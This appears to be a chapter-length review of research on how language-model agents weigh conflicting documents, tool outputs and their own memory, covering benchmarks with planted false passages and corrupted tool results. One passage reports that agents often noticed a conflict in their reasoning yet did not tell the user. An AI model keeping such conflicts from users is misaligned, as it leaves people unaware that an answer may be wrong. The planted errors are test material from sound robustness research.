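Two results can also differ without either being wrong. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sorted such differences by cause, because each cause calls for a different answer:

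| Why the results differ | Example | What the agent should answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question has more than one reading | The "biggest" airport is in Saudi Arabia by land area, but Atlanta's is the busiest | Give both and explain what each one measures |
| Experts or studies disagree | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the debate without taking a side |
| Some results are out of date | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure, and mention older ones only if that helps |
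| One result is wrong | A page gives a television season's final date as its release date | Give the correct date and leave out the wrong one |

In one study, researchers collected 458 questions with real search results and had experts label the cause of any conflict among the results. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the right cause 65.3% of the time. Telling models the right cause raised the share of appropriate answers by 24 percentage points on average, and having them work out the cause first raised it by 9. Without either step, models often gave only one side of a real debate, yet hedged on questions with a single current answer. Only five of the questions involved misinformation, so the collection is a weak test of how models handle sources that are simply wrong.

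### A debate between documents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset that mixes ambiguity with planted errors. Each of its 500 questions asks about a name that belongs to more than one person or thing. For example, a question about Michael Jordan's birth year could refer to the basketball player, born in 1963, or the professor, born in 1956. Each question has one to three valid answers, and each answer has one to three supporting documents. Each question also comes with up to two documents in which a false answer, such as 1998, replaces the correct one, and up to two irrelevant documents. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

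A majority vote works badly here, because the professor may appear in one document and the basketball player in three. Reporting every answer also works badly, because it would include 1998. The agent has to recognise that 1956 and 1963 belong to different people, while 1963 and 1998 are conflicting claims about the same person.

Their method, MADAM-RAG, handles this through a debate:

1. The system gives each document to a separate copy of the same model, which answers the question from that document alone.
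2. Another call to the model, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each copy reads the combined answer and the explanation, and either defends its own answer or revises it.
4. The aggregator writes a new combined answer. The debate ends when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds.

Separating the documents in the first step protects an answer that few documents support, because the copy that read about the professor doesn't see the three documents about the basketball player. The later steps let the system drop claims that prove weak when compared with the others.

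| Model | RAMDocs, all documents in one prompt | RAMDocs, with the debate | Misinformation test, one prompt | Misinformation test, with the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 34.4% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6% | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |

The debate helped much more on FaithEval, an existing misinformation test in which each question has one correct answer. On RAMDocs it gained only two to six points, and about two thirds or more of the responses were still wrong. Accuracy also fell as Wang and colleagues added more false documents, though the debate stayed ahead of the other methods.

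The odds calculation suggests caution about this method, because it doesn't check whether two documents share a source. Three copies of one false page would enter the debate as three independent sources. The debaters are also copies of one model, so they will tend to find the same false claims plausible.

Filtering can also discard good evidence. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on RAMDocs and found that they tend to throw out too much of it when they judge all the passages at once. Locating the conflicts one at a time reduced the loss.

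### Choosing the next check

If the evidence leaves two answers about equally likely, the agent can look for more. A check is useful when its likely result depends on which answer is true. In the slow-website example, suppose the logs would show timeouts 90% of the time whether the database is overloaded or a query has locked a table. Finding more timeouts would not change the odds. But if lock waits appear 90% of the time with a lock and 10% of the time with an overload, finding them multiplies the odds of a lock by 9.

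*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) proposes computing this choice instead of leaving it to a model's intuition. In its example, a garden camera detects someone at the gate with a box late in the evening. The agent would learn more from finding out whether the household is expecting a delivery than from a sharper image of the box, because a burglar can carry a box too.

*ORBITER*, a system by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), builds such checks into an agent that predicts which order a delivery courier will collect next. Nine simpler predictors first rank the orders. A report then lists the leading candidates and the trade-offs between them, such as distance against deadline. The agent calls tools to compare the candidates. Each call must name a candidate, its rival and the result that would change the comparison. A separate critic can request another check before the agent makes its prediction.

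In one case from Shanghai, six of the nine predictors chose an order 376 metres away that was due in eight minutes. Two chose an order 62 metres away with two hours to spare, and one chose a third order. The agent's first check confirmed that the first order was urgent, which fitted the majority's choice but did not rule out a quick stop on the way. A route check then showed that collecting the nearer order first would add only about 13 metres, and the courier would still reach the urgent one in under four minutes. The agent therefore chose the nearer order, which was also the courier's actual choice.

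Across four cities, ORBITER predicted the courier's choice 51.5% to 59% of the time, a relative improvement of 5% to 7% over the best competing method in each city. Replacing the agent's reasoning and checks with a weighted combination of the predictors lowered accuracy by about 6%, and making the agent decide in a single pass lowered it by about 4%. Removing the predictors lowered accuracy by 38%, so most of the performance came from the good candidates they supplied, and the checks added a modest amount. The test measures agreement with what couriers did, which may not have been the best choice.

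Overturning a majority can also do harm. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting "rescues", where the change corrects a wrong answer, separately from "regressions", where it makes a right answer wrong. A method with ten rescues and eight regressions has the same net gain as one with two rescues and no regressions, but a user would have good reason to prefer the second.

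Checks also take time and money, and some cannot change the decision. In the earlier case, A stands at 63% after one 70% tool has returned B. An independent check that is right 60% of the time would leave A ahead whatever it returned. A 70% check would raise the chance of ending with the right answer from 63% to 70%, and a 95% check would raise it to 95%. If a wrong answer wastes an hour, the 70% check saves about four minutes on average and the 95% check about 19. The agent should run a check only if the expected saving is greater than the time and money it takes.

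When two results disagree, an agent can therefore work through five questions:

1. **Do they answer the same question?** Compare the person, place, unit and definition behind each result. If these differ, both results may be right.
2. **Do they refer to the same date?** If the fact changes over time, use the most recent reliable result for a question about the present.
3. **Do they come from the same underlying source?** Count exact copies once, and give partly dependent reports less weight than independent ones.
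4. **Which check would separate the remaining answers?** Before making the call, write down what each answer predicts it will return.
5. **Is that check worth its cost?** Skip it if no likely result would change the decision, or if it costs more than the error it might prevent.

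## Judging supplied text against what the model remembers

The odds calculation tells an agent how much a tool result should change its confidence in an answer it remembers. Models do not usually carry out that calculation, so researchers have measured what they do instead, mostly by pasting a passage into the prompt of a model without tools. In early experiments, some models ignored the passage and others accepted almost anything, and much of this apparent conflict came from differences between the experiments.

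### The standard experiment

Most of these studies follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model a question with no tools or supplied text, and record its closed-book answer.
2. Give it a passage that supports a different answer.
3. Ask again, and record whether the model gives its closed-book answer, the passage's answer or something else.

A common summary of the results is the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = memory answers / (memory answers + passage answers)

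If a model keeps its own answer 20% of the time, follows the passage 50% of the time and says something else 30% of the time, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%, because it leaves out the "something else" answers. Those answers are often wrong.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model should follow a passage that contradicts what it remembers. The passage is usually false because the experimenter altered it. Some researchers still count following it as correct, because they think a reading system should report what its documents say, while others count it as an error.

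### Stubborn models and credulous ones

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used a program to replace every mention of the answer in a passage with a different answer, usually of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. Models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time.

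The models tested were mostly versions of Google's T5 that the researchers had trained further to answer questions from passages, not general-purpose chatbots. Some of the test questions came from that training. The memorisation ratio was 29.5% on those questions and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training, so the models relied on memory mainly for answers they had recently been trained on. Models trained with less relevant passages also relied more on memory, probably because they had learned that the passage often didn't contain the answer.

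Swapping names also makes a passage easy to doubt. Replacing "Washington D.C." with "London", for example, produces a passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave such passages to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and six other models, which tended to keep their own answers. The researchers then had ChatGPT write a fluent new passage to support each contradicting answer. In one, Néma, a town in Mauritania, was "the capital of the Kingdom of France" and had a royal palace and government offices. The same models usually followed these new passages.

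On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7% when two passages contradicted its memory and none supported it. GPT-4's was 8.9% and PaLM 2's was 15.8%. But Vicuna-7B, a small open model, had a ratio of 44.9% on yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, so even fluent passages did not override memory for every model and task.

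Xie and colleagues then showed the models one passage for each side. GPT-4's ratio on PopQA rose to 65.4% and ChatGPT's to 43.0%. The paper calls this confirmation bias, but the odds calculation suggests that preferring the remembered answer is not a fault in itself, because two equally reliable passages on opposite sides cancel out. ChatGPT leaned slightly towards the contradicting passage.

The effect of order is harder to defend, because the order of two passages is not evidence of which is true. PaLM 2's ratio was 38.6% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 72.2% when that passage came second. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 33.3% and 82.8%.

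The length of the contradicting passage also mattered. When the researchers cut it down to its bare answer, the share of questions on which ChatGPT accepted that answer fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. Cutting the supporting passage the same way made almost no difference. This difference may be partly reasonable, since the model already had the supporting passage's missing details in memory. It still matters for agents, because many tools return a bare value with no explanation.

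### Confidence and the size of the error

A model can do well on a test that contains only false passages by ignoring everything it reads. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) avoided this in *ClashEval* by including cases where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong. They wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and news, and altered the correct answer in each document by different amounts. The altered numbers, for example, ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it.

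| Model | Followed the document when only memory was right | Followed the document when only the document was right | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% | 48.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% | 21.5 |

The last column roughly measures how well each model told good documents from bad ones. A model that copied every document, or ignored every one, would have a difference of zero. GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted corrections about equally often, but GPT-4o gave up a correct answer almost twice as often. All six models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

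The further a document was from the truth, the less likely models were to follow it. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation, which the original document gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It kept that answer when the document was altered to say 3, 12 or 300 mg, but accepted 45 mg.

The model was also less likely to follow the document when it was more confident in its closed-book answer, but the effect was modest. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the words of that answer. For every 10 percentage points of extra confidence, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

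Wu and colleagues used this link to build a simple correction. They took the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, ranked each against other answers of the same kind, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but errors from wrongly keeping a remembered answer, which had been rare, became about four times as common. They also note that their documents contain far more errors than real ones would. Where nearly all documents are right, a correction like this could do more harm than good.

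### Three regimes

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that the earlier studies disagreed because they measured three different situations. In the first, the context contains a single passage, and its quality matters most. In the second, something in the context also supports the remembered answer, and the outcome depends mainly on how well the model learned the fact. In the third, the task specifies which source to use, and that instruction outweighs everything else.

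On this account, Longpre and Xie both studied the first situation but used passages of different quality. The comparison starts from a questionable figure. Jeripity Venkata says the models in Longpre's study kept their answers about 47% of the time, but Longpre and colleagues report 20% and 75%. Xie and colleagues provide better support because they tested both kinds of passage on the same models.

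In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models on short false statements, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question. Replacing the statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) made every model more likely to give the false answer, with a median rise of 19 percentage points.

It is less clear that fluency was the cause. Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the unchanged false statement and the question. For one model, Pythia 2.8B, the share of false answers rose from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same paragraph often lowered the share. Adding text to a prompt can evidently change the answer even when that text is unrelated to the question.

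Jeripity Venkata's own experiments don't settle the matter, because they never vary how the passage is written. Each passage is one confident sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." Given only a sentence like this and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Models can therefore follow a false claim that has no supporting detail if nothing else in the context contradicts it.

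Passage quality can't fully explain the first situation either. Longpre and colleagues swapped names the same way throughout, yet the ratio fell from 29.5% to 1.5% when the answers were unfamiliar. The models in *ClashEval* were usually given one document, and the outcome depended on both their confidence and the size of the error. In Jeripity Venkata's single-passage test, Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence 94.7% of the time on obscure facts and 72.0% on well-known ones.

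To create the second situation, Jeripity Venkata put the answer the model had given from memory into an earlier turn of the conversation, then presented the false sentence. The test used 450 PopQA questions, sorted by how many people read the Wikipedia page on the subject. GPT-5.5 now followed the sentence 94.6% of the time on obscure facts and 71.0% on well-known ones. Claude's figures were similar, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed it about 95% of the time on both.

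The prompt in this set-up also told the model that a new source disagreed with it, and that warning alone might have made the model more careful. The second regime also groups two different kinds of support. Xie and colleagues supplied a passage, which a reader could take as evidence, whereas Jeripity Venkata supplied only the model's own earlier answer, which adds no evidence. The effect of the agent's own text belongs with the revision of earlier conclusions.

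### Which side the other passages support

The number of passages matters mainly through how many support each answer. In Xie's tests, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 30.0% when one of three passages supported its memory and 86.2% when two did.

Wu and colleagues supplemented the document that contained the answer with four others chosen for their similarity to the question. GPT-4o then followed false documents 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%, and followed correct ones only slightly less often than before. The extra documents were a poor tradeoff for Claude Opus, whose resistance to false documents improved less and whose rate of following correct ones fell from 90.1% to 77.8%.

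### What the task asks for

Sometimes the prompt specifies which source to use. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflict the same and changed the task. They asked a model about its beliefs in several wordings and kept only the beliefs it stated consistently. They then prepared a passage that agreed with each belief, one that plausibly contradicted it, and one that contradicted it absurdly. For example, if the model believed that boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible passage might attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

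The model had to do one of five things with these passages: copy the sentence that answered the question, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge alone, combine the two, or answer from two conflicting passages. Contradictions did little harm when the model only had to copy a sentence, but they lowered scores on the other tasks, even when the instructions were explicit.

GPT-5.2 could not fully set aside either a supplied passage or its own knowledge when told to. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it gave the answer it believed 89.2% of the time if the passage matched that answer, 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% if the passage was absurd. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on ones that matched its belief.

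More forceful instructions did not reliably help. Changing "try to answer" to "you must strictly" raised Mistral 7B's average score from 45.7% to 49.5%, but lowered OLMo 2 7B's from 45.2% to 30.8%.

Jeripity Venkata found that instructions had a much stronger effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time. When the models were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, but Llama still did so 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

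The results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 look hard to reconcile, since both models were told to rely on their own knowledge. The newer model may be better at following that instruction, but the passages also differed. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so each contradiction had a real source. Jeripity Venkata picked a wrong name at random from answers of the same type and also warned the model about errors. If these differences explain the gap, the task does not simply outweigh the quality of the passage, contrary to the third regime.

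Even wording unrelated to sources can change which answer a model gives. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B never gave the capital it remembered when the prompt ended in a question and "A:", but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". They fed the models raw text without the usual chat format and allowed only ten tokens of output, so a deployed agent may be less sensitive to wording.

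| What changed | Model | Followed the contradicting text before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer appeared earlier, with a note that a new source disagreed | GPT-5.5, well-known facts | 98.7% | 71.0% |
| A supporting passage replaced one of two contradicting ones | ChatGPT | 96.3% | 57.0% |
| Four other documents joined the false one | GPT-4o | 58.2% | 38.3% |
| The prompt called for the model's own knowledge, not the document alone | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |

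The regimes are useful as a warning not to compare figures from different set-ups, but they work less well as a theory because confidence, plausibility and wording each affect the result in more than one regime.

### A check with real documents

A false passage written for an experiment may not resemble anything a search would return. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) therefore used unaltered documents and selected questions that the model had answered wrongly from memory. In these cases the document was right, so following it was correct.

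Across six sets of questions, three open models kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Much more often, they replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, the two models with published averages, did this in about a fifth of cases.

Models kept a wrong answer from memory more often when the document also mentioned it. In one example, a model remembered Beyoncé as the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the headline act but listed Beyoncé as a guest, and the model still answered Beyoncé. To test whether the mention itself caused this, the researchers added the model's wrong answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On one set of questions, Llama 2 7B then kept its wrong answer 12.0% of the time, up from 0.4%.

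These results agree with *ClashEval*, in which models rarely kept a wrong answer when the document was right. Together they suggest that rejecting good corrections is a smaller problem than Longpre's figures implied. Kortukov's results don't show that models can recognise bad documents, because every document in the test contained the right answer. The prompt also included an instruction to extract the answer from the text, which encouraged the model to follow the document.

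### Memory heads and context heads

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, small components that move information from one position in the text to another. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) reported that some heads, which they called memory heads, mainly help the model recall what it learned in training, while others, which they called context heads, mainly bring in information from the prompt. In principle, a developer could weaken the memory heads to make a model rely more on the documents it is given, or weaken the context heads to make it rely on them less.

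The labels are less stable than this suggests. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025), a later study summarised by Fouilhé and colleagues, found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. One likely reason is that the labels describe only what a head mostly does. A head that mainly passes on what the model remembers, but also some of the prompt, could start passing on mostly the prompt when the prompt changes.

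This makes the heads difficult to adjust. A change that works on one type of prompt may fail on another, and the effects of several changes don't necessarily add up. If switching off either of two heads alone makes a model follow documents 10 percentage points more often, switching off both may not add 20 points. Li, Chen and Tong proposed a more robust method that intervenes in two steps.

Fouilhé and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer favored each of the two answers. In every model family, a clear gap between the answers appeared only in the second half of the network. The preference becomes readable there, but earlier layers may already have done much to determine it.

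Even a perfectly reliable adjustment would only push a model towards one source, whether or not that source is right. A setting that helps an agent accept a correct price would also make it accept a wrong one. Developers who use a commercial model through an online service usually can't access its attention heads anyway.

### From supplied passages to tool results

Several of these findings probably apply to agents. An agent is likely to accept a wrong value that is close to the truth when nothing else in its context contradicts it. The wording of its instructions will affect how much it relies on its tools, so a developer who tells an agent to "answer only from the search results" should expect it to repeat any errors in those results.

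The researchers chose the passages in these studies, but an agent chooses its own search query. If an agent wrongly thinks Beyoncé headlined the show, it may search for "Beyoncé halftime show" and get pages full of her name. Kortukov's results suggest this would make the wrong answer harder to correct. A neutral query such as "halftime show headline act" reduces that risk, although none of these studies compared the two kinds of query.

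Most of these experiments put the passage in the prompt, often with an instruction to use it, so some of what looked like credulity was the model following instructions. An agent instead receives a tool result as an observation from a tool it decided to call. MemToC and other tests that use tool results measure that case more directly.

Finally, an agent can say it is uncertain or check another source instead of choosing between its memory and one passage. Xie and colleagues offered ChatGPT "uncertain" as a third choice, but it picked that only 0.6% of the time when it had one PopQA passage supporting its memory and one contradicting it. If an agent remembers a maximum dose of 20 mg but reads 45 mg, it can look the drug up in a second reference before it answers.

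## Judging a tool result against the model's own answer

An agent that follows its tools in nine conflicts out of ten does well only if the tools are usually right. To judge its behaviour, a tester needs to know the true answer, the value the tool returned, and the answer the model would have given without the tool. Without the model's own answer, the tester can't tell whether the agent gave up a correct answer or never had one.

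### Four combinations of right and wrong

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) built a test that supplies all three. They started with ToolHop, an existing collection of multi-step questions in which every step has a working tool call and a verified answer. They removed duplicates, steps that need calculation and questions with disputed answers, which left 542 factual questions, about half of them on history, film or family relations. One question is which actor played Colonel Potter in the television series MASH, and the answer is Harry Morgan. For each question they also prepared a plausible wrong answer of the same type, here McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer.

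The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the question from memory. The prompt asks for a best guess and doesn't allow a refusal.
2. The model sees the question again, together with a tool call and its output. The output is the correct answer, the wrong answer or an error message, and in a control run there is no output at all. The prompt asks the model to use the output "together with your judgment" and rules out another call.
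3. A program compares the final answer with the verified answer, the closed-book answer and the tool's output.

The right response depends on which sources are right:

| Model's memory | Tool result | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give the answer they share |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the answer from memory |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the tool |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reject both, point out the conflict and decline to answer |

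Declining when both sources are wrong is the most demanding response, because the model has to doubt both the tool's answer and its own. Two annotators independently chose the best response to 100 sample conflicts without seeing these labels. They agreed well with each other and nearly always wanted the answer to mention the conflict.

Varlamov and colleagues tested four small models that had been through instruction training, and ran a single check on a larger one:

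| Model | Kept a correct answer against a wrong tool | Followed a correct tool when memory was wrong | Repeated the tool when both were wrong | Declined after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 96% | 85% | 44% |

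The first column of figures shows retention. A program that copied every tool output would score 0%, 100% and 100% in the first three columns, and the small models come close to that. They do distinguish somewhat between right and wrong outputs. On questions it could not answer from memory, Llama 8B followed the tool 93.1% of the time when the tool was right and 78.6% when it was wrong, so it could evidently tell that some of the wrong values were unlikely.

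The 70B model kept more of its correct answers but still gave up about four in five, and it was much worse at declining when the tool broke. It was also from a newer generation and ran in compressed form, so size may not explain the difference. Gemma declined after almost every error message but kept only 9.2% of its correct answers, an extreme case of the gap Kraishan found between how models handle visible errors and how they handle wrong values.

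The ranking of the small models means little because it depends on the wording of the instructions. When Varlamov and colleagues reworded them, retention moved by 7 to 15 points within a single model, and Qwen had the highest retention under one wording and the lowest under another. The wrong answer's distance from the truth mattered less than *ClashEval* suggests. Replacing a close wrong answer with one centuries off, or from another country, didn't significantly raise retention in any of the four small models. When both sources were wrong, though, every model repeated the distant value less often than the close one.

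A model that repeats a tool's wrong answer may still hold the correct one internally. While Llama 8B was writing the tool's wrong answer, the correct answer still ranked first among the candidates readable from its internal state. Gemma was similar, but in Qwen the same method found no trace of the remembered answer, whether or not the model went on to give it.

### Corrupting search, summaries and code

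In *MemToC*, the researchers made the tool call, so a model could not rephrase the query or look elsewhere. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models make their own calls to one of three tools and altered what the tool returned.

They tested web search with 418 factual questions. A language model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer that had once been true or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. The second tool, a sub-agent, returned five-sentence summaries of documents, each with one false main claim. For example, in a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, the sub-agent wrote that the Transformer used convolution instead of attention. With the third tool, a code executor, agents solved 300 arithmetic problems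 by writing short programs. The programs ran normally, but the researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

Two rates summarise the results. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the planted error reached the final answer, counting only runs where the agent received it. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three tries.

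| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. With code, adoption ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, which solves 93.6% of the problems on its own. With search, no model did well, and the lowest adoption rate was 41.1%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. All 14 models correctly answer on their own that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

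Agents adopted less plausible errors less often. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for Germany's chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6%. Agents still adopted an invented name or an absurd number 36.9% of the time. In the arithmetic problems, they adopted 56.3% of the altered numbers that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign.

On 90 of the search questions, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) also adopted the planted answer in 49% to 59% of the runs where they received it. Their override rates were between 33% and 40%, but these figures are rough because each question was run only once. The 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%.

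The search test was also harder than it looks. Yang and colleagues removed the right answer from every result they altered, so an agent that searched again with different words would find the same error. The agent also could not learn that one editor had rewritten all the pages. In the arithmetic test, the researchers altered every printed number, so an agent could have found the fault by running a program that printed 2 + 2.

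On tasks closer to ordinary use, the override rate was 21.4% for math word problems and 47.3% for questions that needed facts from several searches. On another such task, where agents had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, corrupting both tools cut accuracy from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

The highest override rate, 91.9%, needs the most careful interpretation. It comes from a test in which seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents with the help of a sub-agent's reading report. The agents couldn't read the documents themselves, and without the report they chose the right option 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Many of the correct answers they abandoned were probably lucky guesses, and a sensible person would also drop a guess in favour of a report from someone who had read the document.

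Agents seldom mentioned any of this to the user in either study, though they had often noticed a problem. In the arithmetic runs where two Qwen reasoning models adopted the altered number, a conflict came up in their reasoning 88% and 96% of the time.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same kind of wrong information in a message from the user, or under a heading that read "Context". The table shows how often the models adopted it:

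| Where the wrong information came from | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool call | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| The user's message | 77.4% | 36.7% | 1.8% |
| A "Context" heading | 82.7% | 37.4% | 3.8% |

The source made little difference for search results and summaries, apart from a rise under the heading. It mattered much more for arithmetic, where the models rejected nearly every wrong number from a user but accepted two in five from the code executor.

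Part of that gap is reasonable. The agent wrote the program itself and knows what it computes, and Python almost never gets arithmetic wrong. The agent has neither reason to trust a number in a user's message. The conditions also differed in more than the source of the number, because the instructions in the tool runs told the agent to use the tool, and in the other runs it had no tool.

Still, the models could evidently work out the answers, since they did so when a user supplied the number. When the number came from the tool, many of them either didn't do the sum or did it and then deferred to the tool. Developers should therefore test agents with real tool calls, because pasting a wrong number into the prompt would have made these models look almost immune to the error.

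Varlamov and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the words around the value, presenting the same output as either a tool result or a snippet from a document search. With the snippet, Qwen followed wrong values 35 points less often and correct ones 25 points less often, so it became somewhat more selective. Llama 8B followed wrong values 11 points less often and correct ones 12 points less often, so it followed snippets less whether or not they were correct. The other models showed no clear change. Some of Yang's models moved the opposite way with search results, so there is no general rule that models follow tool results more than text.

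### When following the tool is reasonable

A high override rate shows that an agent gave up correct answers, but whether it was wrong to trust the tool depends on how accurate the tool and the model usually are. The agent couldn't know in advance which of its answers were correct.

The small models in *MemToC* had good reason to defer to the tool. Llama 8B answered about 30% of the questions correctly from memory, and Qwen about 12%. The tool was correct half the time, so a model that always copied it would score 50%. When a pilot version of the prompt let Qwen say that it didn't know, it did so on 104 of 107 questions. Many of the answers it later abandoned were therefore guesses that it would not have given if it could have declined to answer. A better model would keep the few answers it was sure of and defer on the rest, but a low retention figure doesn't distinguish abandoned guesses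 from abandoned answers that the model was sure of.

The six models in Yang's presentation test averaged about 53% accuracy without a tool and 94% with unaltered search results. By the same calculation, an agent that believed every search result would do better than one that never searched as long as fewer than about 44% of the results were wrong. Few search tools are wrong that often, so trusting search is a sound default, even though it scores very badly in a test where every result is false.

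Which source deserves the benefit of the doubt can also differ between models using the same tools. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models to answer questions from standard mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests twice, once from memory alone and once with tools alone. They then checked which answer was right when the two differed. For four of the models, as shares of all questions:

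| Model | Answers differed | Only the tool answer was right | Only the memory answer was right | Both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |

GPT-4o should usually side with the tool, and QwQ with its memory. A calculator is equally accurate whichever model uses it, so the likely reason for the difference is that QwQ called its tools badly or misread what they returned. An agent that doubts a result should therefore check its own query first. The study is less clear about which side the models actually took, because Cheng and colleagues define tool bias as the chance of siding with a wrong tool but later describe it as a general tendency to rely on tools. The figures could mean either.

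In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) studied an agent with a tool that is often wrong. The agent, built on Qwen2.5 7B, had to assign each paper in a citation network to one of 40 subjects. It could get a prediction from the tool, a graph neural network, which classifies an item partly from the items linked to it. Its final answer matched the tool's prediction 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, and Wang and Vemuri call the agent a parrot.

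They also measured how accurate each alternative was, sorting the papers by how many of their linked papers shared their subject:

| Linked papers on the same subject | Agent with the network | Network alone | Agent with only the paper's text | Agent that could look up the linked papers' subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 30% | 16% | 13% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 40% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 42% | 81% |

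In every row, the network was far more accurate than the agent's own reading of the text, so copying it was better than ignoring it. The smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B disagreed with the network about 40% of the time and scored 12 to 28 points below it as a result. Wang and Vemuri found that larger models deferred more. Between those two sizes this was an improvement, though they treat it as a failing.

Their stronger evidence of a loss is the last row, where looking up the linked papers' subjects beat the network by 10 points. But that lookup belonged to a separate agent, so the deferring agent couldn't have used it. The deferring agent can fairly be blamed for not checking further. It had a budget of six calls, and the network also provided a score that flagged papers it was likely to get wrong, but in 83% of cases the agent made one call, read the label and stopped.

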